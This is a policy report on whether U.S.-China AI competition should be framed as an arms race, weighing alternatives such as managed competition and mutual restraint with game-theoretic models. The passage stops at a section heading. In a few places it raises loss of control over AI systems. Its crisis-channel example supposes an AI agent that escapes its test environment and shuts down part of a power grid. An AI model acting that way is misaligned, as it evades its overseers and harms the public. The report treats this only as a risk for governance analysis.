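# Alternatives to the AI Arms-Race Frame and What They Imply for Restraint

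## The arms-race frame and the kinds of restraint at stake

The United States and China lead the world in developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and many people, above all in Washington, describe their efforts as a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The White House titled its 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*. President Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

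Scholars, officials and company leaders have proposed other descriptions: a rivalry that the two governments must manage, a competition to be the safest, a lead that one side could use to proceed more cautiously, a danger that both sides share, or a long economic contest. The choice of description can affect whether a policy looks prudent or reckless. This is especially true of restraint, which here means any deliberate choice to develop or deploy AI more slowly, more safely or less widely than one could.

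In this report, a frame is a description of a situation that defines the problem, who the threat is and what counts as losing. The arms-race frame describes AI development as a contest between states in which one side's gain is the other's loss and the first to succeed wins.

### Whether AI is an arms race

Security scholars use "arms race" more narrowly, to mean rival states building up weapons in response to each other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Scholars in this literature tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI, unlike a warhead, is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. They also accept that an arms race in military AI could take place within the wider competition.

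Pascal and Hwang (2019) ask in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* what anyone is racing toward. Machine learning covers tasks from recognising objects in images to composing symphonies, so it is hard to say what a country would have to do to "win" at it. They also expected AI to bring only incremental military improvements for the foreseeable future. That forecast predates ChatGPT and deserves little weight today, but their question about the goal of the race does not depend on it. A critique in Lawfare points out that even on the military side, states go on accumulating dangerous capabilities with no fixed endpoint.

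An arms race, a technology race and a race to superintelligence are different contests. In an arms race, states respond to each other's weapons. In a technology race, states or firms compete to lead in a field, and the prizes include profit and prestige as well as power. In a race to superintelligence, they compete to be first to build AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, in the belief that the winner will gain a decisive and perhaps permanent advantage. Only this last race has anything like a finish line. Evidence for one contest is often poor evidence for another. Chinese subsidies for chipmaking, for instance, show that China is in a technology race, but not that it is trying to reach superintelligence first.

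In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) grants that the companies are moving fast and say they are racing, but doubts that the situation is an arms race, because moving fast is not clearly in a company's own interest. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a related argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states act rationally to survive, a race is attractive. But the same assumptions also make it more likely that a rival will go to war to avoid losing, and that developers in a hurry will lose control of what they build.

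### How the frame works against restraint

The arms-race frame assumes a finish line. If the first to reach it takes everything, the loss from finishing second has no upper bound. A three-month safety test then gives a rival three months of the lead, and a competitor who accepts the frame will see that delay as defeat rather than weigh it against the test's benefits.

In the arms-race frame, rules are seen as handicaps. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a Senate hearing on "Winning the AI Race" in 2025, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." That same month, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that the country would lose to China without it. The measure did not become law.

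Finally, the arms-race frame shifts the burden of proof onto advocates of safety rules. A drug company must show that its product is safe before selling it. Under the arms-race frame, the advocate of a safety rule must show that it will not make the country lose its lead, which nobody can show about a future contest with a secretive rival. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) argues that this turns a choice with several legitimate answers into a binary question of national survival. He finds the same reasoning in diplomacy, where American officials reject binding caps on the most capable models and Beijing warns against any framework that might contain China's progress. In his reading, the only binding commitment in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety is to meet again.

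Abiri finds a milder version of the pattern in China. Beijing dropped the draft's blanket licensing when it issued its generative AI rules in July 2023, and Reuters judged the final text far less onerous. The loosening was narrow, however, because Beijing kept the security assessments and the rules on political content.

### Whether giving up regulation buys security

Abiri calls the policy that follows from the frame the "Regulation Sacrifice," the belief that a country protects itself better by gaining even one month on its rival than by removing dangers through oversight, and so should win first and deal with the dangers later. Abiri takes the security goal as given and asks whether deregulation would achieve it, leaving aside whether the race metaphor is apt. For deregulation to achieve that goal, three things must be true.

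First, the lead must last. Abiri cites figures from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on competing answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 percent in January 2024 and by 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had roughly ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Knowledge spreads through open models and researchers who change jobs, and falling costs make it easier for a follower to repeat a leader's work. Some of this convergence may be an artefact, since an exam cannot separate two models that both score near its maximum. But later observations also suggest a small gap. The Center for China Analysis, in *Misdiagnosing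 the U.S.–China AI Race*, puts a recent batch of Chinese models within a few percent of the leading American models, at about a tenth of the price.

For the arms-race argument to hold, rules must also slow development a great deal. Abiri argues that good rules need not, drawing mostly on other industries. A supervised testing scheme run by Britain's financial regulator cut the time to authorisation by 40 percent. Median review times for new drugs in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress modernised the process. IBM reports that data-provenance standards cut its time for clearing third-party data by 58 percent. This is the weakest part of Abiri's case, because none of these examples concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the drug figures show that a well-resourced regulator can work faster, not that review takes no time. The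 example of Baidu even counts against Abiri's argument. The Chinese company held back its chatbot ERNIE for about six months while regulators finished a mandatory security assessment. This refutes the idea that Chinese firms operate without rules, but it is a serious delay when leads last only months.

The last requirement is that arriving first must make the country safer than the missing safeguards make it vulnerable. Abiri tests this over three periods:

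- Over the next year or so, the main dangers are cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation, and the remedies (labels showing where content came from, disclosure duties, liability) all need regulation.
- Over one to three years, AI may help small groups make biological weapons, and deregulation would remove checks such as the screening of DNA orders.
- Beyond that lies the possibility of losing control: humans could no longer correct or stop an AI system whose aims differ from theirs.

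This argument is persuasive against across-the-board deregulation. A country that removes its own safeguards exposes itself to criminals and terrorists as well as to China, and a lead over China does not protect it from the other two. The argument is less persuasive against someone who believes in a race to superintelligence. Abiri concedes that if a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits, the sacrifice might be rational. Believers expect such benefits because they think AI systems will soon speed up AI research itself, so that a lead of a few months at the right moment could grow into one that no rival can close. Figures about how quickly chatbots converged in 2024 do not refute that view. The argument about control is a better reply, because a country gains nothing by being first to build a system it cannot govern.

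Abiri defends regulation largely by arguing that it need not slow anyone down. This helps the case for safety standards but offers little to anyone who wants to slow AI development deliberately.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The arms-race frame draws much of its force from the claim that China is sprinting toward superintelligence and will get there first if America hesitates. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, disputes this claim in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 manuscript that became a book chapter in 2026. He concludes that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors," in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues. In an extract printed in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he adds that many of its promoters stand to benefit from it through investments and looser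 rules. In his view, the actual race to AGI is between mostly American companies.

The policy record gives him considerable support. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke find no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project and argue that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's main AI blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. It also says that the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" toward general AI, and that the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led sprint would need. The Transformer article grew out of a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh,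 so it is not independent confirmation, although the plans it cites are public.

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, however, have all said they want to build AGI, though their companies spend a fraction of what American laboratories do. The Bank of China has announced a plan to invest 1 trillion yuan, and Beijing has told leading AI figures to avoid travel to the United States. As Abiri records, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in 2018 that China must occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and he returned to the theme in April 2025. This language of rivalry fits a technology race well, but it does not show a plan to reach superintelligence before anyone else.

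China is pursuing AI hard, but the public record up to late 2026 shows no state programme to win a race to superintelligence. Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, and a government with such a programme might well hide it. On the other hand, Western observers have a history of overestimating Chinese AI progress, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). A more serious worry is that China's intentions matter less if its companies are only months behind the frontier, because they could then reach dangerous capabilities without any national sprint. An American official could therefore accept everything Ó hÉigeartaigh says and still be uneasy.

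Talk of an AI race can have real effects even if no race exists. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated such talk and an actual race as separate sources of risk, and warned of corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. Talk of a race can also help to start one, and Werner (2024) describes how in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*. American companies and officials say that whoever leads in AI will dominate permanently. If Chinese leaders believe this, the sensible response is to speed up or to sabotage the leader. Americans then cite the Chinese response as proof that they were right.

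Part of this loop is already visible. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in 2022, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund. But that dispute was over chips, and it remains a prediction that the same thing will happen with superintelligence. Advocates of racing deny the premise of that prediction. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* observes that they commonly believe China would race whatever America did. If they are right, American restraint would achieve nothing. The disagreement is therefore about how much China's course depends on what it sees the United States doing.

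### What the frame's defenders get right

Even Pascal and Hwang, who reject the arms-race frame, think it is worth paying to stay ahead of rivals in military and intelligence uses of AI. Some analysts fear that much more advanced systems could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence good enough to neutralise a nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such systems. Nobody can know in advance whether those countermeasures would work, and a defence ministry will not want to rely on them.

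The argument from first-mover advantage is harder to dismiss. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. People can accept this argument even if they think AI is unsafe. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe, but each fears the other getting it first more than it fears the technology itself.

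The development of the atomic bomb is a partial parallel. In 1942, physicists at Berkeley considered whether such a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) reports that some worry persisted until the Trinity test in July 1945. Fear of a German bomb had helped persuade the United States to accept the risk, but Germany had already surrendered by the time of the test.

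The frame also raises money and attention. Werner, a critic, concedes that rivalry with China is nearly the only message that now wins support from both American parties for large public investments. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Some of this money and attention could serve safety. When OpenAI and Anthropic invoked Chinese competition in their submissions, they also asked for closer cooperation with government on the security risks of powerful models. Safeguards that can be presented as protection against China may do quite well under the arms-race frame, but safeguards that require America to wait will not.

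### Three kinds of restraint and four tests

A mutual slowdown is an understanding among rivals to raise AI capabilities more slowly. Each participant openly gives up time, which makes sense only if its rivals do the same, so the arms-race frame can weaken the case for a slowdown more than for any other form of restraint.

Safety standards require testing, safeguards or reporting but do not themselves cap capability. A country can adopt them alone, and China and the European Union both have binding rules. Critics still say such standards help the enemy. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI."

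An arms-control-style limit is an agreed, checkable ceiling or ban on a capability, an input such as computing power, or a use such as letting AI decide on a nuclear launch. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) judges traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI. One difficulty is that better algorithms will probably, in the long run, let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so a ceiling on computing power would gradually become less effective. Another is fairness. In the 1940s the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. According to one reading that Hatz reports, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

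Export controls on chips belong in none of these categories. They slow the rival and ask nothing of the country that imposes them.

Securing a restraint is only half the problem, since it also has to last. A restraint is politically sustainable if it can survive four tests:

1. The charge of letting the rival win. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation in 2026, on a panel with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.
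2. Suspected cheating. American officials have turned down proposals for a global pause on the ground that authoritarian competitors would simply ignore it. Here suspicion killed the restraint before there was an agreement to break.
3. A change of leaders. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI.
4. A jump in capability. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model that same day, and its performance prompted new calls for deregulation.

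A single statement can meet more than one of the tests. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said DeepSeek's R1 model showed that Trump was right to rescind Biden's executive order on AI, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same."

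## How a frame changes the choice between racing and restraint

A frame is partly a claim about what a state gains by racing, what it loses by holding back and how likely disaster is. It can make a race look unavoidable simply by leaving out the possibility that both sides hold back. In 1903 the British army considered extending a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. A staff memorandum compared three outcomes. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted some money. On that reckoning, Britain should build. But the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, as the political scientist Robert Jervis points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*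 (1978).

### A worked example

Suppose two states must decide at the same time whether to race toward more powerful AI or hold back. If only one races, it gets a payoff of 4 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1.

With these numbers, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 if neither had raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. People who describe the AI race as regrettable but inevitable usually have this game in mind.

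Now add a disaster, such as a war or the loss of control over an AI system, that costs both states 20. There is no chance of it if neither state races. The chance is q1 if one state races and q2 if both do. On average, a lone racer now gets 4 − 20 × q1, a lone restrainer gets −20 × q1, and each of two racers gets 1 − 20 × q2. Two comparisons decide what a state should do:

- Against a rival that holds back, restraint pays if 3 is more than 4 − 20 × q1, which means that 20 × q1 must exceed 1. Joint restraint is then stable, because neither state gains by breaking it. A single racer must create more than a 5 percent chance of disaster.
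- Against a rival that races, restraint pays if −20 × q1 is more than 1 − 20 × q2, which means that 20 × (q2 − q1) must exceed 1. A second racer must add more than 5 percentage points to the chance of disaster.

Depending on q1 and q2, the same two states can find themselves in four different games.

| Chance of disaster (one races / both race) | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race | Game |
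|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% / 4% | 3 | 3.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2% / 10% | 3 | 3.6 | −0.4 | −1 | Chicken |
| 10% / 12% | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1.4 | Assurance game |
| 10% / 20% | 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 | Restraint best in every case |

In a game of chicken, each state wants to race while the other holds back, but a joint race is the worst outcome for both. Each therefore tries to convince the other that it will never back down, so fear of a joint race can produce bluster as well as caution. Jervis lists the usual tactics for convincing the other side, which include making binding commitments and pretending not to understand the danger.

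In the assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so, and to race otherwise. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected value of restraint is 3p − 2(1 − p) and that of racing is 2p − 1.4(1 − p). Restraint has the higher expected value when p exceeds 37.5 percent, so a state can reasonably hold back even if it thinks the rival will probably race.

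The source of the danger matters as much as its size. If people think the main danger is a close contest, with two sides cutting corners and misreading each other, then q2 is high, q1 is low and the game is chicken. Joint restraint becomes stable only if they believe that even one racer could bring disaster on everyone.

### Beliefs about the danger and about the rival

Nobody knows the true values of q1 and q2. Leaders act on their own estimates, so a persuasive frame can change the game even if the technology stays the same.

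Joint restraint can become stable even if the competitors think disaster is unlikely. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses a similar model to calculate how likely disaster must be. A 10 percent chance is enough if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1 percent chance is enough if it is 99 times as bad. One commenter objected that an individual leader might value winning far more than this assumes, because fast progress in AI could let them live more or less forever instead of dying of old age.

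That threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. In the worked example, the 0 for holding back alone does not appear in the first comparison. But how bad losing would be does affect how much a state must trust its rival. Suppose a government in the assurance game comes to see holding back alone as subjugation, worth −5 instead of 0. To choose restraint, it must now be about 85 percent sure that its rival will hold back, up from 37.5 percent. The arms-race frame can therefore prevent restraint even among people who fully accept the danger.

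Each state must also judge what the other believes. Suppose Washington and Beijing both put the chances of disaster at 10 and 12 percent, but each thinks the other puts them at 2 and 4 percent. Each expects the other to race, so both race, although both would have preferred to stop. A state that puts the chances at 10 and 20 percent will hold back whatever its rival does. If the rival puts them at 2 and 4 percent, it will take advantage and race alone, so warnings that persuade only one government may give the other a lead.

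Jervis suggests that a state in this position should stress how much it gains from cooperation and show that it expects the other state to cooperate. He also warns that a rival that thinks the state has no choice but to cooperate can demand concessions.

### What each frame tries to change

The descriptions that people propose in place of the arms race can be read as attempts to change different numbers in the example.

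| Frame | What its advocates try to change |
|---|---|
| Arms race | Raise the payoff for racing alone and lower the payoff for holding back alone |
| Managed strategic competition | Lower q2, the chance of disaster while both race |
| Race to the top on safety | Raise the payoff for holding back alone, by rewarding the more careful competitor |
| Slowing down while keeping a lead | Raise the leader's payoff for holding back alone |
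| Common security | Raise the believed value of q1, and each side's confidence in the other |
| Long economic contest | Lower the payoff for racing alone and raise the payoff for holding back alone |

These changes do not all favour restraint. Managed competition, for example, can make the world safer but a slowdown less likely. If hotlines and crisis talks cut q2 from 10 to 4 percent while q1 stays at 2 percent, the payoff from a joint race rises from −1 to 0.2. The game then changes from chicken to a prisoner's dilemma, so neither state has a reason to yield to a racer any longer.

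A secure lead can make holding back the better choice when the rival races. Suppose the leader would get 1 instead of 0 for holding back alone, and the chance of disaster is 2 percent if one side races and 4 percent if both do. After subtracting the expected loss from disaster, the leader gets 0.6 by holding back against a racer and 0.2 by racing. It would still be tempted to race if the rival held back, because it would get 3.6 by racing and 3 by holding back.

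An economic frame could even support restraint without fear of disaster. If racing alone were worth only 2.5 and holding back alone 1.5, restraint would be the better choice whatever the other country did. But the same frame also makes a joint race look better, because two countries that develop AI quickly might both grow rich. If a joint race is worth 3 or more, neither country has much reason to slow down.

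### Trading safety for speed

Real developers have options between racing and stopping. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that choose how much safety to give up for speed. Each team has a random capability level between 0 and some maximum, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

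Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus "enmity," which ranges from 0 to 1. At full enmity, a team regards its rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Greater hostility between teams and a larger number of teams both raise the risk of disaster. Suppose maximum capability is 1, so that skill and corner-cutting count about equally, and nobody knows how capable any team is. The formulas then give a 50 percent chance of disaster for two fully hostile teams and an 80 percent chance for five. If two teams are only half as hostile, both take every precaution and the chance falls to zero.

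More surprisingly, knowledge can also raise the danger. If two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 percent to 67. A leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. There are exceptions to both patterns:

- When teams are less hostile and skill counts for little, it can be safer for everyone to know all the teams' capabilities than for each team to know only its own.
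- When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger, because the winner will probably be good enough not to need to gamble.

This result complicates any mutual slowdown, because each side needs to know whether the other is complying. An inspector checking a rival's compliance may well also learn how close behind the rival is. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

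Their results depend on strong assumptions: that the first AI settles everything, that only the winner's level of safety matters, that the teams make no agreements, and that a disaster is never worse than victory by a fully hated rival. Anyone who thinks AI could cause human extinction will find the last assumption too favorable to racing.

### RAND's threshold

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the choice as a game in which two countries each develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The country that develops AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the country that keeps the normal pace still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives.

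Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x) × (A − B), before subtracting the cost, c. If first place (A) is worth 10, second place (B) is worth 2, and the careful country wins a quarter of the time (x = 0.25), the gain is 0.25 × 8, or 2. When c is below the gain, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When c is above it, they are in what the report calls a coordination game, which is the assurance game of the worked example. Joint caution and a joint race are then both stable.

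In this model, the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, which amounts to setting q1 equal to q2. A country therefore never has a reason to hold back when the other races, and the game becomes chicken only under conditions that Abraham and colleagues consider unrealistic. They acknowledge that the game would change if a second accelerating country added to the danger.

They also study a version in which the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Ordinary AI products bring in returns in the meantime, and these can favour caution. Suppose that accelerating brings a net gain of 9 if AGI arrives in the current round. If the chance of arrival is 50 percent, caution must earn at least 9 more than accelerating in a round without AGI to be worthwhile. If the chance is 10 percent, an advantage of just over 1 is enough. By this logic, the belief that AGI is imminent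 makes cooperation harder, however dangerous people think AGI is.

Countries can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other breaks its word, though this works only if they can detect a breach. But repeated play can also make competition worse. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, finds this in a model that starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides sabotage each other. Powerful new weapons and the option of striking first have the same effect. The paper does find that growing risks from misuse, misalignment or proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

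Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same benefits and risks, which limits their conclusions more than any other assumption. They also assume that the countries are identical, that governments can set the pace for their companies, and that one of the two countries is certain to build AGI.

### When one side is ahead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the rivals are equal. Two states decide whether to pause or to race toward superintelligence, and a racer that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If both make the same choice, the leading state is more likely to win.

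If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas make a joint pause stable once the harm from losing control is about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. Pausing while the rival races is worthwhile only once the harm reaches about 8.9 times that value. Between those thresholds, the states are in an assurance game. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the threshold for a joint pause from 1.6 to about 0.8, because neither side can be confident that a sprint would succeed.

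If the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning, and losing control is twice as bad as a safe victory is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races, since cutting corners is the laggard's best hope of catching up. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion." A leader that uses its lead to gain time for safety work may therefore face a rival that keeps racing.

Some argue that leaders increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would make a pause more plausible. They cite open letters from researchers, the creation of national AI safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order. But the next president revoked that order, so officials can become less concerned even while experts remain worried.

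### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman also arrive at an assurance game, but by a different argument. They assume, without defending either claim, that the winner of a race would gain a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed and act rationally to survive. These are the two assumptions that make a race attractive, but Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts both should want to avoid one.

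A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, since rivals could match gradual gains. It also requires the ability to overcome a nuclear deterrent. A nuclear-armed rival that saw such a system coming would have reason to attack the data centres and chip plants before it was finished, and the racing state would find it very hard to hide a project of that size. Better security would keep spies from stealing the technology and erasing the lead, but it would also give the rival more reason to attack.

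The sudden leap also makes control harder, because methods that work on weaker systems may fail on much stronger ones, and developers would have little time to invent others. Even if the developers succeeded, the few people in charge of a system that could defeat foreign armies could also overpower their own country's institutions, so a race to protect democracy could destroy it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state would prefer joint restraint even to racing alone. In their illustration, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, a joint race 1, and holding back alone 0. With those values, holding back is the better choice if the rival is more than about 11 percent likely to do the same. They therefore think verification, or checking whether each side is keeping an agreement, could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

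The argument is strong against someone who holds both assumptions. But a government can accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still want to build it. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, the United States thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America does not. If Chinese success is as bad as losing control, going ahead looks safer. To change that decision, someone would have to lower America's estimate of the chance that China will build superintelligence, or its confidence that it can control the technology itself.

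Rendall and colleagues think that many leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence. Their disbelief would make a preventive war less likely, but it would also remove the fear that is supposed to keep both sides out of the race.

### The security dilemma

States can race even if none of them wants to dominate. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe and prompt that state to respond. Jervis's examples include the naval rivalry before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to protect its shipping, but the same fleet could seize German colonies and cut off German trade. Germany's growing fleet could expose Britain to invasion.

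The dilemma is less severe when a state can survive being cheated. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait to see what other powers would do because it was an island with stable politics. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and felt that it had to act early, which threatened those neighbours. American officials debating the hydrogen bomb disagreed about what would happen if the United States held back alone. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters predicted catastrophe.

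Jervis thinks cooperation is most likely when a single betrayal would do little harm but a lasting breakdown would do a lot. States can help create these conditions by allowing inspections and by dividing a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side risks much at any one step. According to the abstract of *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, the dilemma also eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones.

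AI does poorly on several of these conditions. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state cannot count AI capabilities as it counts missiles, and that tests of those capabilities are often inaccurate. Two governments could look at the same systems and each conclude that it would win a war. AI might also help attackers more than defenders, for instance by making it easier to design biological weapons. A model that finds software flaws for defenders to repair can also find them for attackers.

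A government can understand the security dilemma and still not know whether its rival is frightened or aggressive. Officials who ignore the dilemma tend to read a frightened response as proof of aggression, a mistake that was common in the Cold War. Jervis also describes the opposite mistake. British leaders in the 1930s thought Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, and their attempts to reassure him helped bring disaster on Europe. Leaders also cannot bind their successors, so even a state that trusts its rival now may worry about the next government.

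### The stag hunt and relative gains

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that competition in AI is already closer to a stag hunt. In the Rousseau story that gives the stag hunt its name, hunters can catch a stag if they all work together, but each can also leave to catch a rabbit alone. For them, the stag includes preventing dangerous mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the other, as well as the gains from trade and commercial development.

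Their argument rests on a distinction from economics. They define a race as a contest over something that only one side can enjoy and that neither can easily keep from the other. AI models don't fit this definition. One person's use of a model does not stop another from using it, and OpenAI can shut out Chinese users, although anyone can download DeepSeek's models.

This does not establish that the game is a stag hunt, which requires each player to prefer joint restraint to racing alone. Many people can use a chatbot at once, but a state may want to be the only one with the best military AI. Babic and Wong illustrate a race with the scene in *Rebel Without a Cause* in which two teenagers drive toward a cliff. That is a game of chicken, but the usual argument for racing describes a prisoner's dilemma, so showing that AI is not chicken does not refute that argument.

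A more serious objection is that states care about relative gains, or how much they benefit compared with a rival. An agreement that makes both countries richer may still look bad to the one that gains less, because the other could turn its wealth into military power. Even Jervis, who recommends increasing a rival's gains from cooperation, adds that this assumes the gains will not make the rival more dangerous.

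To see how much difference this makes in the worked example, suppose each state subtracts from its own payoff a fraction k of its rival's, not counting the disaster, which hurts both. Joint restraint is now worth 3 − 3k, while racing alone is still worth 4 − 20 × q1, so restraint is stable only if 20 × q1 exceeds 1 + 3k. The chance of disaster must exceed 5 percent if k is zero, as before, 12.5 percent if k is one half, and 20 percent if k is 1, which means a state cares only about its position relative to its rival.

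Concern about relative gains makes restraint harder to sustain but does not rule it out. A government can care intensely about staying ahead and still refuse to run a large risk of destroying itself. This concern would rule out restraint only if states judged even a shared catastrophe by who suffered less, which would mean they no longer put their own survival first.

The objection applies more strongly to the commercial half of Babic and Wong's stag. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, with a 25 percent fee on the sales, and critics including Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of selling out national security. Babic and Wong reply that such trade brings Americans cheaper electronics and gives Washington leverage. Someone who worries about relative gains can accept both benefits and still oppose the sale, because China also gets the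 chips. A warning that prevents an accidental war is much easier to defend, since avoiding the war gives neither country an advantage over the other.

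## Managed strategic competition

In managed strategic competition, two countries compete openly, but within agreed limits and with channels for preventing disaster. The aim is to base the whole relationship on agreements that favour neither side, like a warning to prevent an accidental war.

### Rivalry within limits

Kevin Rudd, a former prime minister of Australia who later became its ambassador in Washington, proposed managed strategic competition for relations between the United States and China as a whole. He set it out in a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, "Short of War," and in a 2022 book, *The Avoidable War*. The proposal has three parts:

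- Each government makes clear which actions it will not tolerate, and both accept hard limits around those red lines. Over Taiwan, for example, Washington would stop sending high-level officials to Taipei, and Beijing would scale back its military exercises.
- Outside those limits, the two countries compete openly in military strength, trade, technology and ideas.
- They cooperate where their interests meet, for example on climate change and pandemics.

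Rudd did not expect the rivalry to end and presented his plan as realist. He said one possible success of the plan would be a convention banning some kinds of robotic warfare.

The underlying idea is much older. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin defined arms control as "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that make war less likely, limit its violence if it comes, or cut the cost of preparing for it. This cooperation could be informal or even unspoken. It could mean fewer weapons, or more of some kinds if they made a surprise attack less tempting. Enemies could have an interest in it without trusting each other or settling their quarrel.

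Advocates of this frame accept that the two countries will keep competing over AI chips, models and military uses. They pick out a few dangers that would hurt both sides and propose a communication channel or a narrow rule for each.

Suppose an AI agent run by an American company escapes its test environment and shuts down part of a Chinese power grid. Beijing cannot tell whether this was an accident or an attack. If the two governments have a crisis channel, Washington can report the accident within hours and explain how to stop the agent. Beijing may suspect a lie, but it has a report to check before it retaliates, and the United States has given up none of its technical lead.

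Managed strategic competition works best against dangers that neither side hopes to exploit, such as terrorists with AI-designed pathogens. It works poorly against cyberattacks, because each government wants protection from the other's attacks but also wants to carry out its own.

### Answering the charge of weakness

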